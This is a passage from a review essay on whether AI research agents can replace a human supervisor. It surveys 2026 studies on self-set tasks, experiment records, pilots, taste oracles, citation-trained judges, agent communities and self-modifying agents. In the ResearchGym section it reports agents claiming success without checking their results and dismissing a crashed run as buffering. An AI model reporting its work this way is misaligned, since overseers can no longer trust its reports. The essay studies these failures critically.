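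These gains are small, but the reference set, unlike a solve rate, brings a person's view of what matters into the proposer's reward, because whoever picks the 32 problems decides what the tasks should be useful for. A laboratory might pick problems from the field it cares about most. However, the method needs worked solutions to the reference problems, and an open research question has none. The laboratory would have to use old, solved problems and assume that whatever helps with them will also help with new ones. When a field changes quickly, as machine learning did after AlexNet, relying on old problems could steer the proposer towards outdated questions.

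### Which corrections come from outside?

A correction comes from outside the system if it depends on something that the model being trained did not produce. The table sorts the signals by whether they come from outside the system and by the four properties of a correction mechanism.

| Signal | Given by | When | What it assesses | Cost of a bad choice | From outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task filter | A program that runs the task | Before any training on it | Whether the task is well posed | A penalty or a discarded task | Yes |
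| Answer check | A program | Same training step | Validity | A lower reward | Yes |
| Solve rate | The solver's attempts, scored by a program | Same training step | Feasibility for this solver | A lower reward | Partly |
| Agreement | The solver's other answers | Same training step | Consistency only | A lower reward | No |
| Novelty check | A comparison with an earlier task | Same training step | Difference from that task | A lower reward | Only the rule |
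| Reference set | Problems that people chose | Same training step | Usefulness for those problems | A lower reward | Yes |
| Model judge | A language model | Same training step | Whatever its criteria cover | A lower reward | If it is a separate model |
| Teacher's attempts (ML-AutoResearch) | GPT-5 and its scoring script | Before the student's training | Feasibility for GPT-5 | A discarded attempt | Outside the student, but mostly from GPT-5 |
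| Prediction error (autoresearch) | A test on fixed data | Five minutes | Whether a change works | Five minutes of computing | Yes |

The corrections are fast and take little compute. In the *CompassPlay* rerun of Absolute Zero, one training step took 163 seconds on eight processors and covered 192 proposed tasks, so a run of 200 steps covered about 38,000. A doctoral student has time for far fewer mistakes, and so has a strong reason to ask beforehand whether a question is worth several years. The proposer has no such reason, because it earns the same reward for a pointless task as for a valuable one with the same solve rate.

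The quality of the outside signals also seems to limit how far a system can improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks signals from the strongest, formal proof checkers, to the weakest, a model's assessment of itself. The systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tended to use signals near the top. Some of this pattern may reflect which subjects researchers have studied, since improvement is much easier to demonstrate in mathematics or code than in a subject where nobody can check the answers.

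The ranking concerns how well a signal can be used to judge an answer. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate problem that a better verifier would not solve. A proof checker can confirm a proof of a trivial theorem as reliably as a proof of an important one.

People still choose the objectives in all of these systems, even when they review none of the tasks. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe five levels of independence, from people judging individual results to a system whose tasks, environments and rewards all develop together. They call the last level idealised, and even there they expect people to supply the original objectives. Absolute Zero writes all its own exercises, but Zhao and colleagues decided that the exercises should be about code and that success should mean matching Python's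 output.

There is no agreed formula to replace those decisions in research. Yu and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to design a reward that captures novelty, scientific impact or reproducibility, partly because the standards for judging a discovery may only become clear after many experiments. Developers have therefore begun looking for substitutes, including libraries of an agent's past experiments, "taste oracles" that stand in for an expert's preferences, and rewards learned from citations.

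## Can an agent's own experiments stand in for a supervisor?

Supervisors stop bad projects, redirect students towards better ones, and set a standard for what matters. An AI agent with a large enough library of its own past experiments might learn to do some of this for itself. Several groups tested parts of this idea in 2026.

### The case for many trials, and the case against

A student needs a supervisor partly because a scientist may finish only ten projects in a career, which is too few to tell good judgment from ordinary judgment. That would take about 44 projects. In one large collection of machine learning experiments, the average trial took about 65 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, an agent with eight processors could finish 44 trials in about 15 days.

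An agent can also record every failure, which published papers mostly leave out, and give the whole record to its copies. The laser builders Collins studied had to visit one another's laboratories and still missed things. An agent's log is also incomplete, but every copy can read it.

However, more trials improve an agent's judgment only about what the score measures. An agent that tried ten thousand times to lower a model's prediction error could learn what lowers it, but not whether lowering it was worth the effort.

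A supervisor also brings experience from outside the student's own projects. An agent that tries 44 variations on one method learns a lot about that method but nothing about the alternatives. Such similar projects also don't meet the 44-project calculation's assumption that each project is a separate piece of evidence.

### What a record of experiments adds

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record of experiments helps a language model predict the results of new ones. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine settings, ranging from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. Each experiment changed something, such as the mixture of training data, and measured the gain over the unchanged version. A language model then predicted the gains from changes it had not seen, either with or without earlier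 records in its prompt.

They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774 across five settings. Records from four other settings still raised the average from 0.628 to 0.729 when the model predicted results in a setting it had no records from.

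Better predictions also led to better choices. In each of eight rounds of a simulated search, the model saw 16 new candidates and could pick three. The best gain it found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting than with no records, and 11.6% larger with records from other settings. So other agents' projects can supply some of the outside experience that a supervisor would bring.

The records also helped much more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.892. Wang and colleagues tried 13 models in that setting, and the worst model with records did slightly better than the best model without them.

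But the five settings in the transfer test were similar. All involved training small models to predict text, with the same measure of error. Even so, results from some settings could mislead in another. Based on similar changes in the other settings, a simple statistical method predicted that a new variant of the training algorithm Muon would improve the model Nanochat by 0.018. The variant made Nanochat worse by 0.036, because Nanochat already used Muon and had no easy gain left. The language model, which had no records, predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035. A supervisor can make the same kind of mistake as the statistical method when giving advice based on a differently equipped laboratory.

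Together, the experiments took 171,862 processor-hours, or nearly 20 years on a single processor. Those that trained a model to write code averaged about 407 hours each. An agent in a field where every trial takes that long would gain experience much more slowly.

### Turning results into lessons

A long log is hard to use, and it may not cover the next decision. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built a system that writes down lessons as it works and runs a cheap test when they aren't enough. Suppose an agent is studying whether adding noise to training images makes an image classifier more robust. The system works like this:

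1. After an experiment, the agent searches its log for events that could affect later decisions. It saves each one as a record of the situation, what it tried and what happened. Failed and interrupted runs count if they reveal something.
2. It distils each record into a lesson with three parts: the conditions under which the finding holds, the finding itself, and what the finding implies for further spending. Here the lesson might be that strong noise ruins accuracy on small images, so weaker noise should come first. The original record stays attached.
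3. When the agent considers a new direction, it retrieves the relevant lessons and judges whether they are enough for a decision. They aren't if the conditions differ, the findings conflict or a crucial question is still open.
4. If they are enough, the agent pursues, revises or rejects the direction immediately.
5. If they aren't, it names the missing piece of evidence and designs a pilot experiment to get it, with a limit of 120 seconds. A plan to use noise on large images would probably need one. The agent then makes its decision.
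6. It adds lessons from the pilot, and from any full experiment that follows, to the library.

The pilot is much like Fischbach's go/no-go experiment, except that the agent both designs it and interprets the result.

Wei and colleagues compared the new system with three other research agents on ARC-Bench, a set of 25 machine learning topics. All four used the same language model. Another language model graded the work, giving a quarter of the score for writing the code, a quarter for running it successfully, and half for drawing conclusions that the results support. The new system scored 0.674, and the best of the others, AutoResearchClaw, scored 0.596. The new system also processed 11.4% less text. Most of its advantage came from better-supported conclusions, but its code was slightly worse.

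Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered:

| Version | Overall score | Score for writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.674 | 0.911 |
| Records kept, no distilled lessons | 0.649 | 0.874 |
| No pilots | 0.565 | 0.798 |
| No library of past experience | 0.506 | 0.671 |

The library made the largest difference, but helping the agent choose better experiments may be only part of the reason. The score for writing code fell sharply without the library, so the agent was probably also using it to remember how it had fixed its programs. The scores don't show how often a pilot led the agent to reject a direction that would have worked.

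The library also starts empty for every topic, so the agent carries nothing over from one project to the next. Wei and colleagues leave transfer between topics to future work and warn that old lessons could do harm in the wrong setting.

### How much a short pilot can tell

Foster and colleagues measured the accuracy of pilots more directly. They took 1,000 pairs of candidate solutions from earlier runs, leaving out near-ties, and asked language models which of each pair had led to the better result. Individual models that only read the plans and code were right 65 to 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% with pilots of up to five minutes, 83% with thirty minutes and 84% with four hours, so most of the gain came in the first five minutes.

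In full runs, pilots gave the agent about 70% of the improvement it would have gotten by running every candidate at each step and keeping the best. With pilots, the agent needed about 15 hours to match the score it reached in 24 hours without them. This is good evidence that an agent can use pilots to make some of a supervisor's decisions about what to stop, at least when the full result would take only hours.

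The way an agent shortened the pilot also mattered. Agents chose less accurately when they used only part of the data, and much less accurately when they left out the learning-rate schedule to simplify training, because some candidates depended on it. A student who simplifies an experiment too much can likewise reject a good idea for a reason unrelated to the idea.

### When accumulated experience doesn't help

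Written lessons may add less than they seem to. In *EverMine*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for formulas to predict short-term returns on cryptocurrencies. Each agent builds a portfolio of up to 30 formulas, and a new formula is useful only if it adds something the others don't cover. One version of the agent could save and revise its own skills, tools and research rules. The other could not, although it kept its full research history.

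Over 18 long runs, Li and colleagues found no consistent gain from saving skills and rules. They then started 48 shorter runs, in pairs, from points partway through the earlier ones. Both runs in a pair began with the same history and portfolio, but one had the accumulated skills and the other had only the original set. Neither set of skills gave a consistent advantage.

This fits the small effect of distillation in Wei and colleagues' system, where removing the lessons but keeping the records lowered the score only from 0.674 to 0.649. An agent that can already read what happened may gain little from a rule based on it. In the search for formulas, a rule could also go out of date because each success changed what the portfolio still needed.

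The rules agents formed from experience also led them to reject some formulas that would have improved the portfolio if added alone. But when Li and colleagues submitted all the rejected formulas one after another for each of two batches, the final portfolio got slightly worse. The rules missed some opportunities but were reasonable overall. A supervisor's refusals can have the same mixed record, but few supervisors can go back and test them.

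### What agents do in a dead end

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents that had no library of lessons and no adviser. Its five tasks, divided into 39 subtasks, each came from a machine learning paper that a leading conference had singled out in 2025. Each task left out the paper's new method but kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods used for comparison. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the strongest older one.

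An agent using GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks on average. It beat the older methods in 1 of 15 attempts, scoring 0.589 against 0.463 for the published method.

All five problems had known solutions, so the agents' approaches caused the dead ends. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results didn't improve. The agents spent most of the extra time retrying and debugging.

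The agents also tended to settle on one idea early. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, more than 20 attempts used variations of the same method under different names. Another task was to split materials science texts into useful units. The human researchers had collected thousands of documents and built a new dataset, but the agents always wrote pattern-matching rules. In both cases, a supervisor might have helped by asking what else the agents had considered.

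Some agents were confident without good reason. One reported that its system was in a strong state when it was scoring about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. It made such claims after changing the code or starting a job, without checking that anything worked. Another agent watched a log file that had not grown for eight hours because the training had crashed. It noticed the frozen timestamp but decided that the computer was probably buffering the output.

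Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether better ideas would solve the problem by telling the agent the main idea of the missing method. On the materials task, the hint raised its score to 83% of the published method's, up from 49% in its best earlier attempt, but the older method already reached about 99%. On another task, the agent seemed to understand the hint, but its program never generated the training data the method needed. The researchers conclude that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them. These were 2025 models, so the success rates are probably out of date, but the results still show that an agent can run many experiments without learning when to change its approach.

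### Borrowing one researcher's taste

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology had a similar problem with an agent that kept making small refinements to its best design. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes two changes they made. The agent must now write a prediction, and what would count as the prediction failing, on an "experiment card" that nobody can alter once the experiment runs. They also added an oracle called kkanbu, which stores one researcher's views about what makes research good.

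The oracle holds 54 statements, most of them with reasons and links to related statements. The researcher supplied 12 directly. The rest came from interviews in which a language model asked the questions and the researcher approved or edited the answers. One is that "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". When the agent asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant statements and a language model answers in the researcher's voice. The agent consults the oracle about what to read, which experiment to run, how to analyse the result and which open question to pursue next.

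Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without the oracle on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of obstacles. Each version worked on eleven lines of research. The robots trained at one obstacle density and were tested at six, and results in the most crowded rooms counted most.

| | With the oracle | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Predictions that failed, out of completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
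| Best score from training (out of 100) | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments on adapting the robot after training | 5 | 0 |

Neither version went back to refining its best design. The version without the oracle recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because its card required 3. Zhang and colleagues plausibly credit the cards and the rest of the structure for this. But both versions had them, so the evidence is a comparison with an earlier system rather than a controlled test.

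The oracle didn't improve the best score from training, but with its advice the agent reached 92.4 by adding a filter that steers an already trained robot away from collisions. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test rooms to pick the best of five settings.

The kinds of experiments the agent tried did differ between versions. Five of the 79 experiments adapted the robot after training, and all five were in the version with the oracle. This would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they show the oracle proposing the collision filter. But the researcher's profile already listed this kind of adaptation as worth exploring, so the oracle was passing on a person's interest, much as a student might try a method because a supervisor keeps mentioning it.

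The oracle also seemed to prevent repetition. When the oracle was used, a lesson from one line of research reached another within a day, whereas without it, the same fault in the robot's training examples was identified separately in seven lines before it was acted on in any of them. A shared list of failures might have achieved much of this without a model of a researcher's taste.

The version without the oracle produced the best example of an agent redirecting itself. After two experiments failed, the agent investigated why and found that the expert controller never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million frames of training examples. The agent made new examples in which the expert braked and sidestepped, and got the best trained robot in the study. This resembles Alon's advice to look for a new problem in the results of a failing project.

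The comparison has serious limits. It covers one simulated task and one person's taste, and a different researcher ran each version. Both versions' rules already required explanations and rewarded performance in unfamiliar conditions, which are central to that person's taste. The main text says that the version without the oracle had no other access to that person's views, but an appendix mentions a fixed summary of them for that version. So the study may understate how much guidance would help an agent that had none.

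The oracle is also a limited imitation of a supervisor. Its contents didn't change during the study, and it never checked whether its earlier advice had worked. Some of its ideas became the failures that used the most resources, and its predictions were right no more often than those of the version without it.

### Does an agent have to do its own exploring?

Some people argue that nobody can acquire research taste without doing research. Reasoning alone can't reveal every property of an unfamiliar system, so researchers have to learn from experience in each field which experiments are most informative, though curiosity and careful planning may carry over from other fields. On this view, a supervisor can speed up this learning but can't replace it, and an agent with enough experience might eventually need no supervisor.

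The first part of the argument fits the evidence well. In the study by Wang and colleagues, real results improved a model's predictions far more than additional reasoning did. But the model learned from a written record of experiments it hadn't run. Even without that record, it could predict results moderately well in the five text-prediction settings, presumably from what people had written about earlier research. Someone has to run experiments, but an agent can use other people's results to choose what to do next.

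Doing research isn't enough to build taste either. The agents in ResearchGym did research, but they kept trying the same recipe. An agent has to try things that differ enough to be informative, and then accept the results. People can enforce some of this, for example with experiment cards, and a supervisor does it by asking awkward questions.

### Stopping, redirecting and setting a standard

Of a supervisor's roles, deciding when to stop has the best-tested substitute. Records and short pilots both helped agents avoid poor experiments in several kinds of machine learning task. Both methods depend on an early sign related to the final result, and research doesn't always provide one, as the Glasgow physicists found with Moscow's sapphire.

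The evidence on redirecting is mixed. One agent got from two failed experiments to a much better idea by itself, while others kept trying variations of an idea that wasn't working. The oracle widened the search, but it drew on a person's views and didn't clearly lead to better results.

None of these experiments tested a substitute for the supervisor's role in deciding what matters. People chose the topics and decided what would count as a gain, and the oracle could only apply a standard that someone had already given it. AI developers don't seem to have handed this part of the job to agents, and the METR assessment that Kanke cites found no evidence that the developers it covered relied on agents for budget decisions. To test a substitute, researchers would have to let an agent propose its own measure of success, run the research with that measure and with one chosen by people, and have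 scientists judge the results without knowing which measure was used.

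## Can an agent learn from a community's verdict or bear consequences for its choices?

An agent with no standard of importance could adopt the scientific community's. Scientists have cited, ignored and built on millions of papers, and a model can learn from that record what they tend to value. Developers have also set up communities of agents that review one another's work, and systems that favour agents with good results. These give an agent something like the feedback a scientist gets from referees and hiring committees. But the citation record covers other people's papers, not the agent's own, and a bad choice has little consequence for the agent.

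### Learning taste from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained one model to predict which papers get more citations, then used it to train another model to propose ideas. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It has three stages:

1. They took 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. Papers with 40 and 28 citations would qualify, but papers with 40 and 30 would not. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.
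2. A language model, the judge, reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one. It earns 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. It tries each pair several times, and training makes its correct attempts more likely.
3. Another language model, the thinker, reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several ideas for follow-up work, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas, one that beats two of the other three earns 0.67.

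The table shows how often the larger of the two main judges was right. An answer counted as right only if the judge picked the correct paper in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Referees' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
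| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

The judge's training therefore carried over to later papers and, to a lesser extent, to fields it had not trained on. With physics papers in its training data, it reached 81.2% in physics. It also improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs of papers that shared a subfield and an author who was a computer scientist, and on pairs with closely matched topics. So it was probably not just learning which authors or broad topics attract citations.

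However, GPT-5.4, a strong general model without this training, scored 81.6% on papers from the training period, only about one point less than the trained judge. The test pairs for that period were also easier than the training pairs, because the two papers differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. Telling a clear success from a much less cited paper is the kind of decision human referees also find easier. The results don't show how well the judge would choose between two strong papers.

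The evidence that the thinker has good ideas is weaker. Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and a majority preferred the trained version's idea 81.5% of the time. But a thinker rewarded by an untrained judge still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement came from training on a language model's judgments, whether or not that judge had learned from citations. No scientist rated the ideas in this comparison and nobody carried them out, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

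### A verdict on other people's finished papers

A single career produces few outcomes to learn from, but the judge learned from more than 700,000 citation comparisons, each pooling the choices of many readers. If scientific taste consists partly of patterns too faint to notice in one person's projects, a model trained this way could pick them up.

Relying on a record of the past may not matter much while a field is stable, since the judge did as well on papers from 2025 as on earlier ones. A sudden change would be a harder test, which researchers could run by training a judge on machine learning papers published before AlexNet and checking whether it recognises the importance of deep neural networks. Tong and colleagues define scientific taste in terms of long-term impact, but they counted the 2025 papers' citations when the papers were at most about 19 months old, so this test measures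 early attention. A judge that does well on such a test might have rated the protégés of future prizewinners as poor choosers of problems, because their papers had fewer citations for about ten years.

Averaging readers' choices removes some noise, but it also removes disagreement. Disagreement makes a single review unreliable, but it gives an unusual paper a chance of finding a sympathetic referee at the next conference. If a thousand agents trained against one judge, an idea that the judge scored low would have no chance of a better score from another.

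A more serious problem is that the judge learned from papers that had results to report, so it was not trained to predict whether the work would succeed. The thinker also writes each idea as if it were the abstract of a finished paper. Suppose idea A has a 10% chance of working and would then get 100 citations, while idea B has a 60% chance and would get 40. The expected citations are 10 for A and 24 for B, so B is the better choice if citations are the goal. A judge that compares only the two abstracts would tend to rate A higher. Tong and colleagues leave feasibility to future work.

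Finally, the community has never responded to anything the thinker proposed. A scientist whose paper gets no attention learns something about their choice of problem, even if slowly and unreliably. The thinker learns only from the judge's predictions, so if it finds a style of abstract that the judge overrates, no reader will correct the error.

### Communities of agents

Developers can get faster responses to an agent's own work by having other agents read it. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) describes a network in which agents review one another's reports without knowing who wrote them. Accepted reports go into an archive, and an agent's reputation rises when later reports cite one of its archived reports.

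Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, studied Station, a community of six AI agents based on three companies' models, on questions with no score to guide the research. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments, exchange messages and submit papers to an internal archive, where a reviewer agent decides which to accept. Each agent takes one turn per tick, the community's unit of time. An agent can stay for at most 150 ticks, but a successor can inherit its name, private notes and style of research, forming what the researchers call a lineage.

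Du and Chung worried that agents without a score would drift towards easy questions and then argue that these were important. They therefore added two mechanisms:

- One agent becomes the Supervisor. It makes each of the others write a proposal and stay with it for at least 60 ticks, but it may not suggest directions itself.
- Every 50 ticks, each agent must stop for a "Meta Reflection", in which GPT-5.5 plays an outside human expert and criticises the agent's recent work.

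In three tasks, the agents received the main question of a recent conference paper but not its findings. One question was whether an AI system trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. The researchers had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, and another model counted how many the agents rediscovered. An author of the box-pushing paper checked a sample of 66 of that model's decisions and agreed with 97% of them. The table compares Station with two systems that had at least as much time for experiments. One uses a lead agent that delegates work, and the other uses a central search procedure.

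| Task | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing system | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |

These differences are large, but they don't show that the community caused them, because Station also mixed models from different companies and organised the work differently. Without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Station still rediscovered 57.9% of the findings on the planning task, so those mechanisms explain only part of its lead there. The test removed both at once, so it isn't clear which one helped. Station's average across the tasks had already reached 61.2% after 100 of the 300 ticks, and it rose only to 62.7% by the end.

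### Following the crowd, and a lasting taste

A community can also teach its members to copy one another. Du and Chung were evidently concerned about this, because some of the Meta Reflection prompts are questions about whether an agent is simply following a leaderboard or the direction its peers prefer. But these tasks had no leaderboard, and the study did not measure how often agents followed one another.

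Another prompt is meant to give the agent a lasting research taste. It instructs GPT-5.5 to consider the convictions that guided leading researchers in the field, choose the one that best suits the agent, and write a policy for keeping it after failed experiments. The example is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for years before most of his field took them seriously.

This was one of 11 prompts that the system drew at random. An agent that lives for 150 ticks reflects about three times, so if all prompts are equally likely, its chance of getting this one is about 25% (1 − (10/11)³). The study doesn't report whether agents that got it kept their taste or did better work. Agents did stay with a project longer, for 67.0 ticks on average compared with 55.5 without the two mechanisms, but the Supervisor's 60-tick rule could explain that difference without any change in taste.

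The reflections did sometimes improve an agent's choice of question. One agent had been studying how the game-playing system keeps track of walls and corridors, which has little to do with planning. After a reflection, it applied the same analysis to the movable boxes, where planning matters.

Overall, though, the agents' judgment was poor. An author of the original paper on planning rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they concentrated on minor details. This is one person's opinion, and the rater may have favoured the original paper's approach. But the agents had no way to get such an opinion during the run, and the closest they came was GPT-5.5's guess at what a human expert would say.

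Another of Station's results shows how useful outsiders can be. Language models can pick up another model's trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on unrelated text that the other model wrote. The agents found that this transfer got stronger and then weaker as they enlarged the small set of parameters being trained, and human researchers independently reported the same pattern. Du and Chung cite a later correction by Lawrence Feng, who had no connection with the agents' community and found that the pattern disappears with enough data and a learning rate chosen separately for each size.

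### Agents told to be novel

Asking agents for novelty might make them explore more widely. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared five methods of generating ideas, from a single prompt to systems in which several agents debate proposals or enter them in a tournament. Every method's prompts asked for novelty, and one asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Each method started from sets of five related papers and used up to five language models. Together, the methods produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas.

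The researchers compared the ideas with human papers by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They also compared keywords and citations.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
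| Citation score, estimated for AI ideas from similar papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were more similar to one another and to their starting papers than the human work was. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas contained a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. So the agents mostly kept research questions that someone else had chosen and changed the methods.

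Agent Laboratory, the system instructed to be unlike anything seen before, produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers, with a distance of 0.382, so the instruction may have had some effect. But its ideas were also the most alike of any method's, with an average distance of 0.541 between them. They apparently differed from the starting papers in much the same ways each time.

Some of these comparisons are biased in people's favour. The human work used to measure distance from the five starting papers consisted of later papers that cited at least one of them, and a paper can cite another in passing while studying something quite different. The citation estimate is also rough, since a human paper's neighbours predict its own citations only weakly (a correlation of 0.155). Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, matched people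 on estimated citations but produced the narrowest range of ideas, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily explore more.

### Keeping the agents that score well

Scientists don't only hear what others think of their work. Their results also decide who gets to continue, and some AI systems apply a similar kind of selection to agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent and let it produce modified versions of itself:

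1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with ten and continuing to more if it does well.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a poor score. Otherwise the system discards it.

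A simplified version of the selection rule would divide an agent's score by one plus its number of working children, which would often favor a weaker agent with few children over a stronger one with many. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has three working children would get 0.10, while one that solves 20% and has none would get 0.20 and be twice as likely to become the next parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 20.0% for the original. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that kept only its latest working agent did worse, so keeping weak agents seems to have helped.

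The parent chooses what to change, but its own position hardly depends on whether it chose well. If the new agent is broken, the system discards it, and the failure doesn't even reduce the parent's chance of being picked again. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that comes closer to holding a parent responsible. It guides selection by how productive all of an agent's descendants are, much as Ma and colleagues judged mentors by their protégés.

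People set the goal in the original system by choosing the programming tasks and fixing the selection rule. In *Hyperagents* (2026), another successor, agents can also change the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### Competing for computing time

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a community of about ten thousand AI researchers that offers the closest thing to an academic career for agents. A few hundred of these researchers are principal investigators, each with a lasting identity, a record of past work and a set tolerance for risk. They belong to labs that compete for computing time.

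A person called the mayor announces a topic and a budget. Each investigator in the invited labs either proposes a project or writes an argument against doing the work. Three model judges then score the proposals separately, one on method, one on value and one on boldness. The best proposals get funding, and each funded investigator directs about a hundred other agents.

The mayor first asked the labs to improve the initial training of language models, and their work converged on building a larger model from a smaller trained one. One lab reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other labs tested the underlying claim and did not all agree. Asaria and colleagues treat the disagreement as the community's current position, and the mayor has announced another round to settle it. No outsider has reviewed the papers yet, and nobody has compared this setup with another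 way of organising the same agents and computing time.

### Reputation, cost and independent judges

The table compares these systems with the self-set training tasks described earlier.

| System | Lasting reputation | Cost to the agent that chose | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Only a test score | None for a broken descendant | Yes, but only of programming |
| Research City | Yes | Little, since a negative result costs no credit | Not yet |
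| Proposer of training tasks | None | A lower reward, which changes its parameters | Partly, when a program checks answers |

A proposer gets the most direct correction of the three, because a low reward immediately changes how it chooses tasks. Scientists learn less reliably from their mistakes. But the proposer's reward measures difficulty or a similar property, not whether a task is worth doing, and after the update nobody remembers which agent set a pointless one.

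Research City keeps such records, but reputation works only if an agent can't easily escape it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that operators can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities. An agent with a bad record could return under a new name. The paper suggests that operators earn credits by reviewing work and use them to submit their own. This would limit careless submissions, but the operator would bear the consequences, and an agent would change its behavior only if the operator trained or instructed it to.

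An agent may not need to bear consequences at all. Consequences matter here if they change the next choice, and training can do that without anyone losing a job. But what people give up for a project is also evidence of how strongly they believe in it. When a postdoc spends three years on a topic, colleagues learn that somebody who knows the field well thinks it is worth three years. An agent's proposal doesn't provide that evidence, because it takes almost no effort to write. One small call for proposals in Research City drew close to a hundred, and Asaria and colleagues are considering an application fee or a limit for each lab.

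Developers could create artificial penalties for bad choices. In *Traxia* (2026), a proposed publishing system, an agent can stake some of its reputation on a paper. It loses reputation if the paper is later retracted and gains some if others can reproduce the results well enough. Suppose every paper is either retracted, which loses the agent 10 points, or reproduced, which gains it 10. A routine paper with a 95% chance of being reproduced would earn 9 points on average, while a bold one with a 60% chance would earn 2. Agents trained to protect their reputation would learn to back routine work, just as Gross and Bergstrom's scientists prefer safe projects. A larger bonus for important results would help, but someone would still have to decide which results were important.

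Independent judges are the hardest to provide from inside a system. In Station, GPT-5.5 powered one of the six agents, wrote the code for everyone's experiments, supplied the outside expert's criticism, wrote the final reports and graded them. A human author's check suggests that the grading was accurate, but it doesn't make the criticism independent. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes that agents sharing a model or similar training data should not count as independent confirmation. By that standard, Research City's three judges could count as a single judge answering three different questions. Asaria and colleagues plan to have people read the papers that score above a threshold. This would help, but people would never see good work that the models had rejected.

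### Would an agent without a career take more risks?

The lack of consequences could be an advantage. An agent doesn't need a salary to keep working, so the reasons for caution in Gross and Bergstrom's model don't apply to it. If scientists are cautious because they fear for their careers, agents should be bolder.

So far, agents don't seem to be bold. The judge of boldness in Research City scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the judges of method and value, even though labs lose no credit when a project fails. Asaria and colleagues note that the judge may be too harsh, which they could check by changing its instructions and scoring the same proposals again. But the agents in Tang and Yang's comparison also stayed close to familiar work when told to be novel, and those in Station often chose easier questions. None of these agents had a career to protect. Their caution probably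 comes from their training, as in the diversity collapse of self-set tasks, so it persists even when they have no reason to fear failure.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives the best support for the narrower claim that a system does better when it tolerates temporary failure. It kept weak agents and eventually got a stronger one from a line whose performance had dropped twice. Station's results on the planning task also improved when agents had to persist and reflect. In both cases, though, people designed the rule that kept the system going through setbacks, and the agents did not choose to take the risk.

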